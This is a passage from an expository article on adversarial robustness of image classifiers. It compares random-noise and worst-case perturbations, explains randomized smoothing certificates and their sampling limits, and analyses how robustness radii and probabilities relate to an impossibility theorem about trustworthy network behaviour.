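Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with normal and Laplace noise. At a strength of 0.1, the ordinary network's result fell from 61.65% under uniform noise to 44.2% under normal noise and 43.24% under Laplace noise, while the adversarially trained network stayed above 94%. The order of the training methods did not change. This suggests that noise used in place of the real disturbance can be good enough for comparing training methods, although these three kinds of noise are much more like each other than like fog.

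In September 2026, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, linked the probability to the loss that training reduces. They state their result in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but it simplifies to

probability of a correct label ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss of any wrong answer)

With the usual loss, −ln of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, a wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.693. An average loss of 0.01 under noise therefore guarantees that the network answers correctly with a probability of at least 0.986. The bound can be loose, because a few confident mistakes raise the average sharply. If 1% of changes cause mistakes with a loss of 5 and the rest give zero loss, the average loss is 0.05 and the bound is 0.928, but the true probability is 0.99.

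Most of this research tests a narrower range of random changes than those used to motivate it. Of the 15 papers on evaluation in Zhao's survey, 12 add random noise to the input values, and only two study changes such as rotating or shifting the picture. A network that has a 99% probability of behaving correctly under random noise may still fail in rain, or when the sun is low behind a sign.

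## How the radius and the probability are related

In the small example, the radius and the probability rank the inputs above 6 in the same order, because the input is a single number and noise can only push it up or down. An image has thousands of pixels, so a network can have a very high probability of robust behaviour but a small radius on the same image. To get a guaranteed radius from a probability, researchers replace the network with a vote among its predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

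### Noise that almost never reaches the boundary

Suppose an image of a digit has 784 pixels, and the decision boundary near it is flat and lies at an L2 distance of 5. If we add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every pixel, the squared changes add up to about 784. The noise therefore typically moves the image by about √784 = 28, more than five times the distance to the boundary. Yet the image crosses the boundary only about three times in 10 million.

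This is because only movement straight towards the boundary counts. The noise is spread over 784 perpendicular directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. To cross the boundary, it has to move the image at least five standard deviations in one particular direction, which has a probability of Φ(−5) ≈ 0.0000003. Someone who knows this direction can change the label by moving the image slightly more than 5 along it. If the image had four pixels instead of 784, noise of the same overall length would have a standard deviation of 14 in each direction and would cross the boundary 36% of the time.

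(Noise this strong would drown a real digit. Dividing every length by ten gives more realistic values and the same probabilities.)

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a similar result for noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. If an image with n pixel values lies at a distance r from a flat boundary, and δ is at least r, then

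Pr(the label changes) ≤ ½ (1 − r²/δ²)^(n/2)

With n = 784 pixels, r = 5 and δ = 28, the bound is about 1.5 in a million. Doubling the number of pixels while keeping r and δ the same lowers the bound to about five in a trillion.

Frequent failures show that the radius is small. For a linear classifier with two labels and noise that changes each pixel independently by at most a, Giraudon and colleagues prove that the label changes with probability at most exp(−r²/(2a²)), where r is the L2 radius. If the label changes 1% of the time, the radius is therefore at most about 3a. Rare failures don't show whether the radius is large or small when the network's decision boundary may have any shape.

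A large radius guarantees a high probability of robust behaviour only when the noise is likely to be shorter than the radius. The label stays the same under every change shorter than the radius, so the probability of robust behaviour is at least the probability that the noise is shorter than the radius. In the example with 784 pixels, this lower bound is close to zero because the noise nearly always has a length of about 28.

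### Networks that withstand noise and fail under attack

Sutton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real networks. They trained small networks to tell pairs of classes apart and tested two existing networks for ImageNet. For each image that a network labelled correctly, they moved the image in the direction that raised the loss fastest and recorded the shortest change that altered the label. They then tried 2,000 random changes, up to two, five or ten times as long as that change, and counted the image as vulnerable to noise if any of them altered the label.

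| Test images | Label altered by an attack | By noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

The noise figures are shares of the images that the attack altered. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes.

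The last column makes noise look more harmful than it is, because an image counts even if only one of 2,000 random changes causes a failure. The failure rate was 4.15% for one picture of a cat and only 0.2% for a picture of an aeroplane.

The theorem explains the pattern but not its size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if the boundary were flat, noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary would cross it at most about once in 10 million tries. With 2,000 tries per image, almost no image should fail, but about 40% did. The boundaries are probably not flat, and the attack searched in only one direction, so it may have missed closer parts of the boundary.

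Adding noise during training barely reduced the networks' vulnerability to attack, and strong noise made them less accurate. A gap between the classes can also help hide this vulnerability from tests that use random changes. In a simplified model with a gap of fixed width, Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance that a random change alters the label shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. Without a gap, typical inputs lie so close to the boundary that this chance never falls below a fixed level.

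### Turning a probability into a radius by voting

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses random noise to protect a network against input changes chosen to fool it. The method turns an existing network into a "smoothed classifier", which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an input, runs the network on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It then returns the label that the network outputs most often.

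Suppose the network gives its most frequent label with a probability p above one half. Then no change to the input with an L2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

To see why, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the input. An attacker who changes the input by a length s moves the whole cloud by s. We know that the network gives the top label to a share p of the original cloud, but not where the failures are. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst arrangement puts all the failures beyond a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's change. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the near side, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. After the move, the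 top label's share is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ )

The top label's smallest possible share after a change of length s exceeds one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the worked example, a change of length 1 reduces that share from 99% to 63% in the worst arrangement of the failures, so the label still wins the vote.

The proof does not depend on how the network works. No one can prove a larger radius from p alone, because a network with exactly this flat boundary would be a counterexample.

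For the small example, the formula gives the robustness radius itself. At the input 8 with σ = 1, the label stays "stop sign" with probability 0.977, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, the distance from 8 to the boundary at 6. In the example with 784 pixels, p = Φ(5) likewise gives a radius of 5.

Brau and colleagues explain this more generally by pointing out that σΦ⁻¹(p) never changes by more than the distance the input moves. The robustness radius has the same property, which is why σΦ⁻¹(p) can serve as a lower bound on a radius.

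With more than two labels, the top label can have less than half the votes. If its probability is p and every other label has a probability of at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For example, σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2 give a radius of 0.18.

### What the certificate covers

The certified radius applies only to the vote, so the original network may still change its label under a tiny change to the same input. Suppose the network in the small example outputs "stop sign" above 6, except between 7.99 and 8.01, where it wrongly outputs another label. At 8.02, its robustness radius is only 0.01. But noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves the input into that interval less than 1% of the time, so the vote at 8.02 is still "stop sign", with a certified radius of 1.89.

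A manufacturer who wants this guarantee must therefore build the vote into the car and run the network many times for each picture. Cohen and colleagues found that a vote with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture. Their program abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker may be able to make the vote almost even, and so force the program to abstain, with a change shorter than the certified radius.

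### The number of samples limits the radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the top label, the lower bound is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, this gives a certified radius of 1.14, compared with 1.16 if p were taken to be 0.99.

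The loss is much greater when the true radius is large. Even if the network gives every copy the same label, it may fail on a small share of the copies that were not sampled. With n copies and a permitted error probability of α, the best lower limit on p is α^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001, this gives the following limits.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius for any σ | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
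|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Using ten times as many copies raises the cap on the certified radius by only about half of σ. The cap is visible in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which compares several smoothing methods on handwritten digits with σ = 0.25. The best method is correct and certified for 96.9% of the images at a radius of 0.75, but every method scores zero at a radius of 1. With 100,000 copies, no radius above 0.95 can be certified at this noise level, however robust the vote is.

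Sutton and colleagues argue that methods based on noise, including smoothing, need exponentially many samples in high dimensions to find any failures. This is a good objection to searching for adversarial examples with noise, but it is weaker against smoothing, which can use stronger noise. In the example with 784 pixels, certifying the full distance of 5 with σ = 1 would take about 24 million noisy copies, even if all of them kept the label. With σ = 2, the noise crosses the boundary about 0.6% of the time, and 100,000 copies are enough to certify a radius of about 4.9. However, a real network has to recognise the picture under the stronger noise, which is harder.

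Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, and *LipNeXt* notes that most studies of smoothing certify at most 1,000 images because of the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certifies images almost ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gets larger radii from the same 10,000 copies by typically dividing the permitted error among the equivalent of three to five labels, instead of all 1,000 ImageNet labels as a simple method must.

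The certificates also remain statistical. *LipNeXt* calls even an error rate below 0.1% unacceptable where security requires an absolute guarantee. Certificates computed without sampling avoid this kind of error, but they can be wrong for other reasons, as Tobler and colleagues found when they tested a released program.

### Stronger noise costs accuracy

The certified radius is proportional to the noise level σ, but more noise also hides more of the object in the picture. Although Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on noisy pictures, the smoothed classifiers still became less accurate as the noise increased.

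| Noise σ | Correct labels | L2 radius tested | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

More recent methods remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy pictures, and then pass the result to an ordinary classifier. They can therefore use a strong classifier without retraining it on noise. For instance, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a classifier that labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet validation pictures correctly.

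The trade-off remains, however. In the same study, taking a majority vote over the labels given to several restored versions of each noisy picture raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. Voting raises the certified radius of easy pictures, which already receive the correct label most of the time, by making that label more probable, but it can also make a wrong label more probable on difficult pictures.

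### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing with normal noise gives an L2 radius, which we have to divide by the square root of the number of pixel values to get an L-infinity radius. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.0026, less than one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would work better for other distances. Later papers largely ruled this out for L-infinity. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that normal noise gives essentially the best possible dependence of the certified radius on the input dimension d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that, for any noise, the probability of a correct label is not enough by itself to certify a useful share of inputs at an L-infinity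 radius much larger than 1/√d.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, calculate how strong the noise would have to be. For a method that works with every possible network, the average squared noise in 99% of the pixels must be at least of the order of

d ε² (1 − g)/g²

where ε is the L-infinity radius and g is the gap between the scores of the two leading labels. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values, the usual epsilon of 0.031 and a gap of 0.5, this means a standard deviation of roughly 2.4, ignoring a constant factor. The pixel values themselves only run from 0 to 1. Blum and colleagues conclude that for large enough images, the noise will swamp the useful information.

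That conclusion may be too pessimistic for pictures that differ only in resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution pictures stay recognisable under stronger noise. If each side of a picture has four times as many pixels, we can average blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise to a quarter. The network can then tolerate four times as much noise, so the L2 radius is four times as large. Since √d is also four times as large, the L-infinity radius stays the same. This works only to the extent that neighbouring pixels contain the same information.

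Another way around the limit is to collect more information than a single probability. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling, which also measures how the network behaves under a second noise distribution. The paper includes a proof that this method can certify L2 radii that grow in proportion to √d, which would cancel the division by √d.

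### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results were the best at the time, when only smoothing could certify networks on ImageNet. Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change can now also be certified on ImageNet, without sampling. *LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, gives these results for its largest networks.

| Dataset | L2 radius | Correct labels | Correct and certified |
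|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet networks have two billion parameters and certify a picture in a single run. They score 22.4% at a radius of 1, well below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019 with a much smaller network. A lower score at large radii is therefore one drawback of certificates without statistical error.

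*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), which covers one of the newer methods that use noise, reports scores of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, both the highest in its own comparison. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1.5 covers a change of just under one brightness step in every pixel.

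Methods that remove noise with a diffusion model still perform very well on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) outperforms all other methods in a published benchmark except the diffusion-based ones, and it runs nine to 12 times faster than those.

All these scores are lower bounds on the true robust accuracy. According to *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), the real radius of a classifier is often at least twice the certified one. In the paper's own tests, which used networks that predict numbers instead of labels, the smallest successful change was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius.

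## Whether the two measures escape the impossibility theorem

The impossibility theorem concerns a yes-or-no property, so it does not apply directly to a radius of 2 or a probability of 0.977. Hornischer asks whether such numbers allow more than the yes-or-no notion does, but leaves the question open. The same paper partly addresses it for the probability, giving a version of the theorem for random changes and an example with two inputs that avoids triviality, but has no such analysis for the radius. The argument about the radius that follows and the calculations on the number line are not Hornischer's, although they rely on the same definitions. They suggest that both measures escape the theorem as long as they remain numbers, and that most of the difficulty returns once someone sets a minimum value and requires every input with the behaviour to meet it.

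### Robustness with a stated range

The theorem uses the same word, "robustly", in all four principles, and the radius lets us say how robustly. A behaviour is robust to range a at an input if the network shows it on every input closer than a. This holds exactly when the radius is at least a. At the input 8, the label "stop sign" is robust to every range up to 2, but not to 2.1.

By the triangle inequality, moving to a neighbouring input changes the radius by at most the distance moved. A behaviour that is robust to range a + b at x is therefore robust to range b at every input closer than a to x. For example, the label is robust to range 2 at the input 8, so taking a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, it is robust to range 1.5 at every input between 7.5 and 8.5.

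This loss is what stops the chain of small steps from 8 before it reaches 6.

Logicians worked out this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Logics of metric spaces* (Kutz, Wolter and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of someone who wants a house in London at least 5 miles from any factory or motorway but within a mile of a tube station. The estate agent knows that every tube station has a factory or motorway within 3.5 miles. Any house within a mile of a station is therefore within 4.5 miles of a factory or motorway, so the agent can reject the request without looking at any houses.

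### Where the proof breaks

The proof of the general theorem turns on inputs that are trickable into a behaviour p. With ranges, an input is trickable within e if the network does not show p on it but does show p on some input closer than e. The Countermodels and Moore-closure principles together require a clear borderline case, which is an input s where being trickable within e is itself robust to some range d. Two things follow:

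1. The network lacks p on every input closer than d to s.
2. Since s itself is trickable, the network shows p on some input z closer than e to s.

The input z must therefore be at least d but less than e away from s, which is impossible exactly when d is at least e. Hornischer's proof always reaches this contradiction because it uses one notion of robustness for both statements, which amounts to setting d equal to e.

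The small example contains such a borderline case. With e = 0.5, the trickable inputs are those above 5.5 and up to 6. This interval includes every input closer than 0.25 to 5.75, so 5.75 is trickable within 0.5, and robustly so to range 0.25.

For a boundary with "stop sign" on one side only, d can be at most half of e, because the trickable strip is only e wide. Other shapes allow a larger d. For example, if a network outputs "stop sign" everywhere except from 5.5 to 6.5, then every input in this interval is trickable within 0.51, and the input 6 is robustly trickable to range 0.5. The triangle inequality therefore adds no restrictions beyond those in the two statements above.

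Removing one contradiction does not show that the four principles are compatible, and with one adjustment the small example can show this too. As shown earlier, "not trickable" is fragile at 5.5, so its radius there is zero. We can avoid this by calling an input safe if the network outputs "stop sign" on it, or if the label's absence has a radius of more than 0.5. The safe inputs are then those below 5.5 and those above 6. This changes the status of a single input, which no measurement could isolate. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh et al., 2022) makes the general point that any imprecision makes a set indistinguishable from the same set with its boundary added.

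If we count "stop sign" and "safe" as the trustworthy behaviours, all four principles hold.

| Principle | With ranges | In the small example |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | If a behaviour has a positive radius, the network shows it | True by the definition of the radius |
| Robustness | A trustworthy behaviour has a positive radius wherever the network shows it | True of both, since neither holds at its own boundary |
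| Countermodels | If a trustworthy behaviour is absent anywhere, its absence has a radius of at least 0.25 somewhere | At the input 3 for "stop sign" and at 5.75 for "safe" |
| Moore-closure | If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is being safe from tricks into it | "Safe" covers "stop sign", and repeating the construction on "safe" adds no new inputs |

The label is nontrivial because it has a decision boundary at 6. The example also works in any number of dimensions, because the label can depend on only one input feature.

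A defender of the theorem could object that the table changes the principles instead of satisfying them. The theorem still applies if "robustly" must mean the same thing everywhere. For example, if it always means "to some positive range", Countermodels still fails. But using two ranges seems reasonable because they answer different questions. An engineer who asks whether a change of up to 0.5 could produce a false "stop sign" is thinking of an attacker. How far the answer holds for neighbouring pictures is a separate question, so the two ranges need not be equal.

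### A minimum radius for every input

Suppose a regulator requires a radius of at least 0.5 wherever a network outputs "stop sign". This is fixed-range robustness again, so on a path-connected input space only a trivial label can meet the requirement. The same is true for a minimum of 0.01, 0.0001 or any other positive number, so any non-trivial behaviour on such a space has radii arbitrarily close to zero.

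Harding and Shapirovsky (2026), in *On Modal Logics of Connectedness in Metric Spaces*, turn this collapse into an axiom. For networks, it states that if a behaviour is present on one input and absent on another, then some input with the behaviour lies less than *a* from an input without it. They show that the axiom holds in exactly those spaces where a chain of steps, each shorter than *a*, connects any two points. They also prove that the axiom and the ordinary laws of distance yield every law of such spaces expressible in a language with "within a given range", "somewhere" and the usual logical connectives. So in this language, the connectedness of the input space has no consequences for robustness beyond the collapse and what follows from it.

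The axiom also shows that a gap between the classes permits any minimum radius up to the width of the gap. If no realistic input lies between 5.7 and 6.4, every input labelled "stop sign" has a radius of at least 0.7, so any minimum up to 0.7 is harmless. Stored images have such gaps because brightness comes in steps. With 256 levels, two different images are at least 1/255 apart in L-infinity. If every combination of pixel values counts as an input, every image therefore meets a minimum radius of 1/255, but any larger minimum forces the label to be trivial.

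A minimum radius that only a stated share of inputs must reach does not fall to zero. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that the label "stop sign" covers those from 6 to 10. The table shows how many of the "stop sign" inputs reach a given radius.

| Minimum radius | Share of "stop sign" inputs that reach it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.04 | 99% |
| any positive number | less than 100% |

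The impossibility theorem does not apply to the robustness margin, which Kielhöfer and colleagues define as the radius that 95% of correctly labelled inputs reach. The theorem's chain argument needs every input with the label to pass, but the margin allows 5% to fail, and the chain stops when it reaches one of them.

A regulator could also require a minimum radius only on clear examples, such as a radius of 1 on every input above 7. Inputs between 6 and 7 may then receive the label without meeting this requirement, which again stops the chain. Pichler and Tagliaferri take a similar approach, but without a numerical threshold. Both approaches require a way to identify clear examples without relying on the label, since the network outputs "stop sign" at 6.1 as well as at 8.

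### Logics with ranges and degrees

Engineers who design robots and control systems already use a logic in which statements have degrees instead of only being true or false. Signal temporal logic describes how a quantity should behave over time, for example that a robot must always stay out of some region. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) gives the usual definition of the robustness degree, which is how far a signal can be perturbed before the statement about it changes truth value. This is the robustness radius with a sign, positive for true statements and negative for false ones. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) has an example much like the stop sign, in which the statement "the signal exceeds 3" has a degree of 2 when the signal is 5.

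*Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) lists the simple rules that programs use to compute degrees. Negation reverses the sign. "A and B" takes the smaller of the two degrees, and "A or B" takes the larger. "Always during this interval" takes the smallest degree in the interval. In the paper's example, one robot movement has a degree of 0.1, while another has −0.05 because it enters a region that the robot should avoid.

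These rules can underestimate the true radius. The earlier network that flags pictures below 9 always shows "stop sign or flagged", so this behaviour has an infinite radius. At the input 8, however, the rule gives only 2, the larger of the degrees 2 and 1. The sign of the degree is still reliable. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the standard result that a positive degree implies the statement is true and a negative degree implies it is false.

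We can use the same rules to find the clear borderline case. The label "stop sign" has the degree x − 6, and its absence has the degree 6 − x. For "some input within 0.5 has the label", we take the largest degree within that range, which is x + 0.5 − 6. "Trickable within 0.5" joins the last two statements with "and", so its degree is

the smaller of 6 − x and x − 5.5

This is −0.1 at 5.4 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 5.75, the same input and range as before. Signal temporal logic does not define trustworthy behaviour, so its results alone do not answer Hornischer's question. But they show that a logic of degrees can describe borderline cases without contradiction.

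In other logics, statements are still either true or false, and the numbers appear in the operators, as in "everywhere within 0.5". *On distance logics of Euclidean spaces* (Agnew, Gutierrez-Hougardy and colleagues, 2025) gives the three laws that govern all such operators. A point is within any range of itself, distance is the same in both directions, and distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Every other law of ranges that holds for all distances follows from these three.

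Engineers could use such a logic to check whether a list of robustness requirements is consistent before they train a network. Kutz and colleagues show that a program can always decide this for a fairly rich language. If the language can also describe rings, as in "between 0.5 and 1 mile away", no program can decide every case. *A Logic for Metric and Topology* (Wolter and Zakharyaschev, 2006) combines "within range a" with "within some range", so its logic covers both the fixed-range and the varying-range notion of robustness. For distances in general, a program can decide this logic too, although the time it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the requirements. On the ordinary plane, the logic is undecidable.

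The number of dimensions also affects which laws about closeness hold. On a line, if three inputs are each closer than 1 to a fourth, at least two of them must be closer than 1 to each other. This is false on a plane, because the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.1 are all about 0.64 from its centre. Agnew and colleagues prove that each added dimension removes some such laws. An example on the number line can therefore show that a combination of requirements is possible, but a law that holds on the line may not hold for images.

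### A pass mark for the probability

Under Hornischer's probabilistic definition, a behaviour is robust at an input if the probability that it persists after a random change is above a threshold τ. Its absence is robust if the probability that it is absent after a random change is above τ. The definition belongs to Markovian logic, which describes the probability that a random step from one state leads to a state with a given property.

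Corollary 3 of Hornischer's paper applies the impossibility theorem to this definition. If τ is at least one half and the four principles hold, with weak factivity in place of Factivity, then no trustworthy behaviour has a probability between 1 − τ and τ on any input. With a pass mark τ of 0.9, every probability must be below 0.1 or above 0.9. Hornischer states the result for finitely many states, where the probability can jump between these ranges. On a connected input space with normal noise, the probability changes gradually and cannot skip the values in between, so it would have to be above 0.9 on every input or below 0.1 on every input.

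Weak factivity requires extra conditions here, because a behaviour can be highly probable without being present. Its first half, that a network never both robustly shows and robustly lacks the same behaviour, holds whenever τ is at least one half. For the other half, Hornischer introduces a condition called coherence. It requires that, if a behaviour is robust at an input, the probability that noise leads to inputs where the behaviour is not robust is at most τ.

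Coherence can fail. In one of Hornischer's examples, noise swaps two inputs with probability 3/4, the pass mark is 2/3, and the network shows a behaviour only on the second input. The behaviour then counts as robust at the first input, because noise usually leads to the second. But it is not robust at the second input, because noise usually leads back to the first. Coherence is guaranteed if the noise leaves every input unchanged with probability at least 1 − τ.

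Normal noise never meets that guarantee, since it almost certainly changes the input at least slightly, and it can violate coherence itself. Suppose a behaviour is present only between 7 and 9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At 8 the behaviour survives with a probability of 0.683, so it passes a pass mark of 0.68. It passes only within about 0.1 of 8, and noise takes the input out of this band 92% of the time. In principle this gives another way to avoid the theorem, by rejecting weak factivity, but it is unattractive because the failure depends on a difference of 0.003 between the probability and the pass mark.

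### Two inputs that avoid triviality

Hornischer shows that the probabilistic definition allows non-trivial behaviour if we give up Countermodels. The example has two inputs, a and b, and a pass mark of 2/3. Noise leaves a unchanged with probability 3/4 and otherwise turns it into b. It leaves b unchanged half the time and otherwise turns it into a. The network shows a behaviour p on a but not on b.

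| Input | Shows p? | Probability of p after noise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 3/4 | p is robust |
| b | no | 1/2 | neither p nor its absence is robust |

The network shows p only where p is robust, so the Robustness principle holds. The noise is coherent, so weak factivity also holds. Moore-closure holds because the absence of p is never robust, which makes "not trickable into p" the same behaviour as p. But Countermodels fails for the same reason. The network lacks p at b, but there is no input where it robustly lacks p.

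The definition can also cover language models, whose words are sampled at random. In Hornischer's example, a model receives the prompt "Tell me an interesting fact about Paris", and the behaviour is that the answer mentions Paris. A state is a prompt together with one answer, and the behaviour is robust if a large enough share of the model's answers to that prompt mention Paris.

All answers to a prompt share the same probabilities, so coherence holds automatically. But the Robustness principle becomes very strict, because it requires the model to show the behaviour either never or in more than a share τ of its answers to a prompt, where τ is a pass mark above one half. A model that mentions Paris in 40% of its answers to "Name a European capital" violates the principle, because 40% is above zero but below τ. The Robustness principle therefore makes the behaviour trivial here without the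 other three principles.

### A pocket of failures on the number line

The network that outputs "stop sign" everywhere except from 5.5 to 6.5 is a continuous version of the example with two inputs. The table uses a pass mark of 0.65 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Input | Outputs "stop sign"? | Probability of "stop sign" after noise | Does the label count as robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
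| 3 | yes | 0.994 | yes |
| 5 | yes | 0.758 | yes |
| 5.49 | yes | 0.660 | yes |
| 5.52 | no | 0.656 | yes |
| 6 | no | 0.617 | no |

The probability is above 0.658 wherever the network outputs "stop sign", so the Robustness principle holds. At 5.52 the label counts as robust although the network does not output it, which violates Factivity but not its weaker version. The probability that the label is absent peaks at 0.383 at the centre of the pocket, so its absence is never robust. Countermodels therefore fails, and the label is not trivial.

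This works because the pocket is small compared with the noise, so the noise easily carries an input out of it. A network might give a default output such as "no obstacle" everywhere except in a few narrow pockets. But then the outputs in those pockets are the ones a driver most needs to rely on, and they are never robust.

The Robustness principle fails instead in the original small example, where the network outputs "stop sign" for every value above 6. The absence of the label is robust far below 6, so Countermodels holds for the label. But just above 6, the network keeps the label with a probability only slightly above one half (0.54 at 6.1). Any pass mark above one half therefore leaves a strip where the network outputs "stop sign" but not robustly, which violates the Robustness principle. The strip runs from 6 to about 6.39 with a pass mark of 0.65, and to about 7.64 with a pass mark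 of 0.95. The second strip is more than three times as wide as the one that a fixed range of 0.5 leaves.

The same happens in any number of dimensions if the inputs with the label form a bounded region. If a flat wall slides towards the region from far away until it touches, the whole region lies on one side of the wall. Normal noise moves an input at the point of contact to the other side half of the time, so inputs of the region close to this point keep the label with a probability of at most slightly more than one half. A label can meet the Robustness principle with a higher pass mark only if its inputs surround the failures, as they do in the pocket.

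A label can satisfy both principles if the pass mark is very low. If the pocket is 1.55 wide and the pass mark is 0.55, the label survives with a probability of at least 0.56 wherever the network outputs it, and the probability of its absence also reaches 0.56 at the centre of the pocket. Countermodels then fails only for "not trickable". But for a single pocket on a line, no pass mark above about 0.56 allows this, and few engineers would call a label robust if it changes 44% of the time.

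We can repair the proof for probabilities as we did for the radius, by using two strengths of noise. Take the original boundary at 6 and a pass mark of 0.7, and call an input trickable if the network does not output "stop sign" on it but noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces that label at least 30% of the time. All inputs from 5.5 to 6 are then trickable. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps the input 5.75 within that strip with probability 0.988, so 5.75 is robustly trickable. This removes the contradiction but not the fragile strip above 6. To remove that strip too, we would have to let the noise shrink near the boundary, and then almost every network would pass, as with a range that may be arbitrarily small.

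### Several behaviours at once

With a pass mark for probabilities, several labels can also each count as robust when the labels together do not, a problem the radius does not have. Suppose a car's camera sees five signs, and each label survives noise with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. With a pass mark of 0.9, each label is robust, but the probability that all five survive is 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so the five together are not. If the failures are not independent, that probability can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95.

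Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Anyone who accepts every statement that is at least 99% probable will accept, for each ticket, that it loses, and must then conclude that no ticket wins. The radius avoids this paradox because, by the earlier rule for "A and B", if five labels each have a radius of at least 0.5, all five together also have a radius of at least 0.5.

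A similar failure affects simple inferences. Hornischer gives an example with three inputs, a, b and c, where noise leaves each input unchanged half of the time and turns it into each of the others a quarter of the time. The network shows p on a and b, and q only on a. With a pass mark of 2/3, p and "if p then q" are both robust at a, since each has a probability of 3/4, but q is not, since its probability is only 1/2.

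The theorem still applies to a notion of robustness with such weak logic, because its proof splits conjunctions into their parts but never combines separate claims into a conjunction. Splitting is always valid for probabilities, since a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts.

Hornischer suggests the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief as a possible answer to the lottery paradox. Roughly, the theory requires a statement to be highly probable and to stay so when further relevant information comes in. The five labels fail this test. If we learn that noise has changed at least one of the first two labels, the probability that the first one survived drops from 0.95 to 0.49. None of the five labels would then count as robust, so the paradox does not arise.

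How strict stability is depends on which information counts as relevant. At the input 8 in the small example, "stop sign" survives normally distributed noise with probability 0.977. If we learn that the noise has moved the input either to 6 or below, or to between 8 and 8.01, the probability that the label survived drops to 0.15. Under continuous noise, we can construct similar information for any label whose probability of surviving is below 1. If all such information counts, a label is robust only if it is certain to survive. For noise spread uniformly over a fixed range, this is almost the same as fixed-range robustness. Stability can therefore be a useful notion between the two measures only if the relevant information is limited. Hornischer leaves the detailed application of the theory to networks for future work.

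## Whether geometry, overlapping classes and learning theory still set limits

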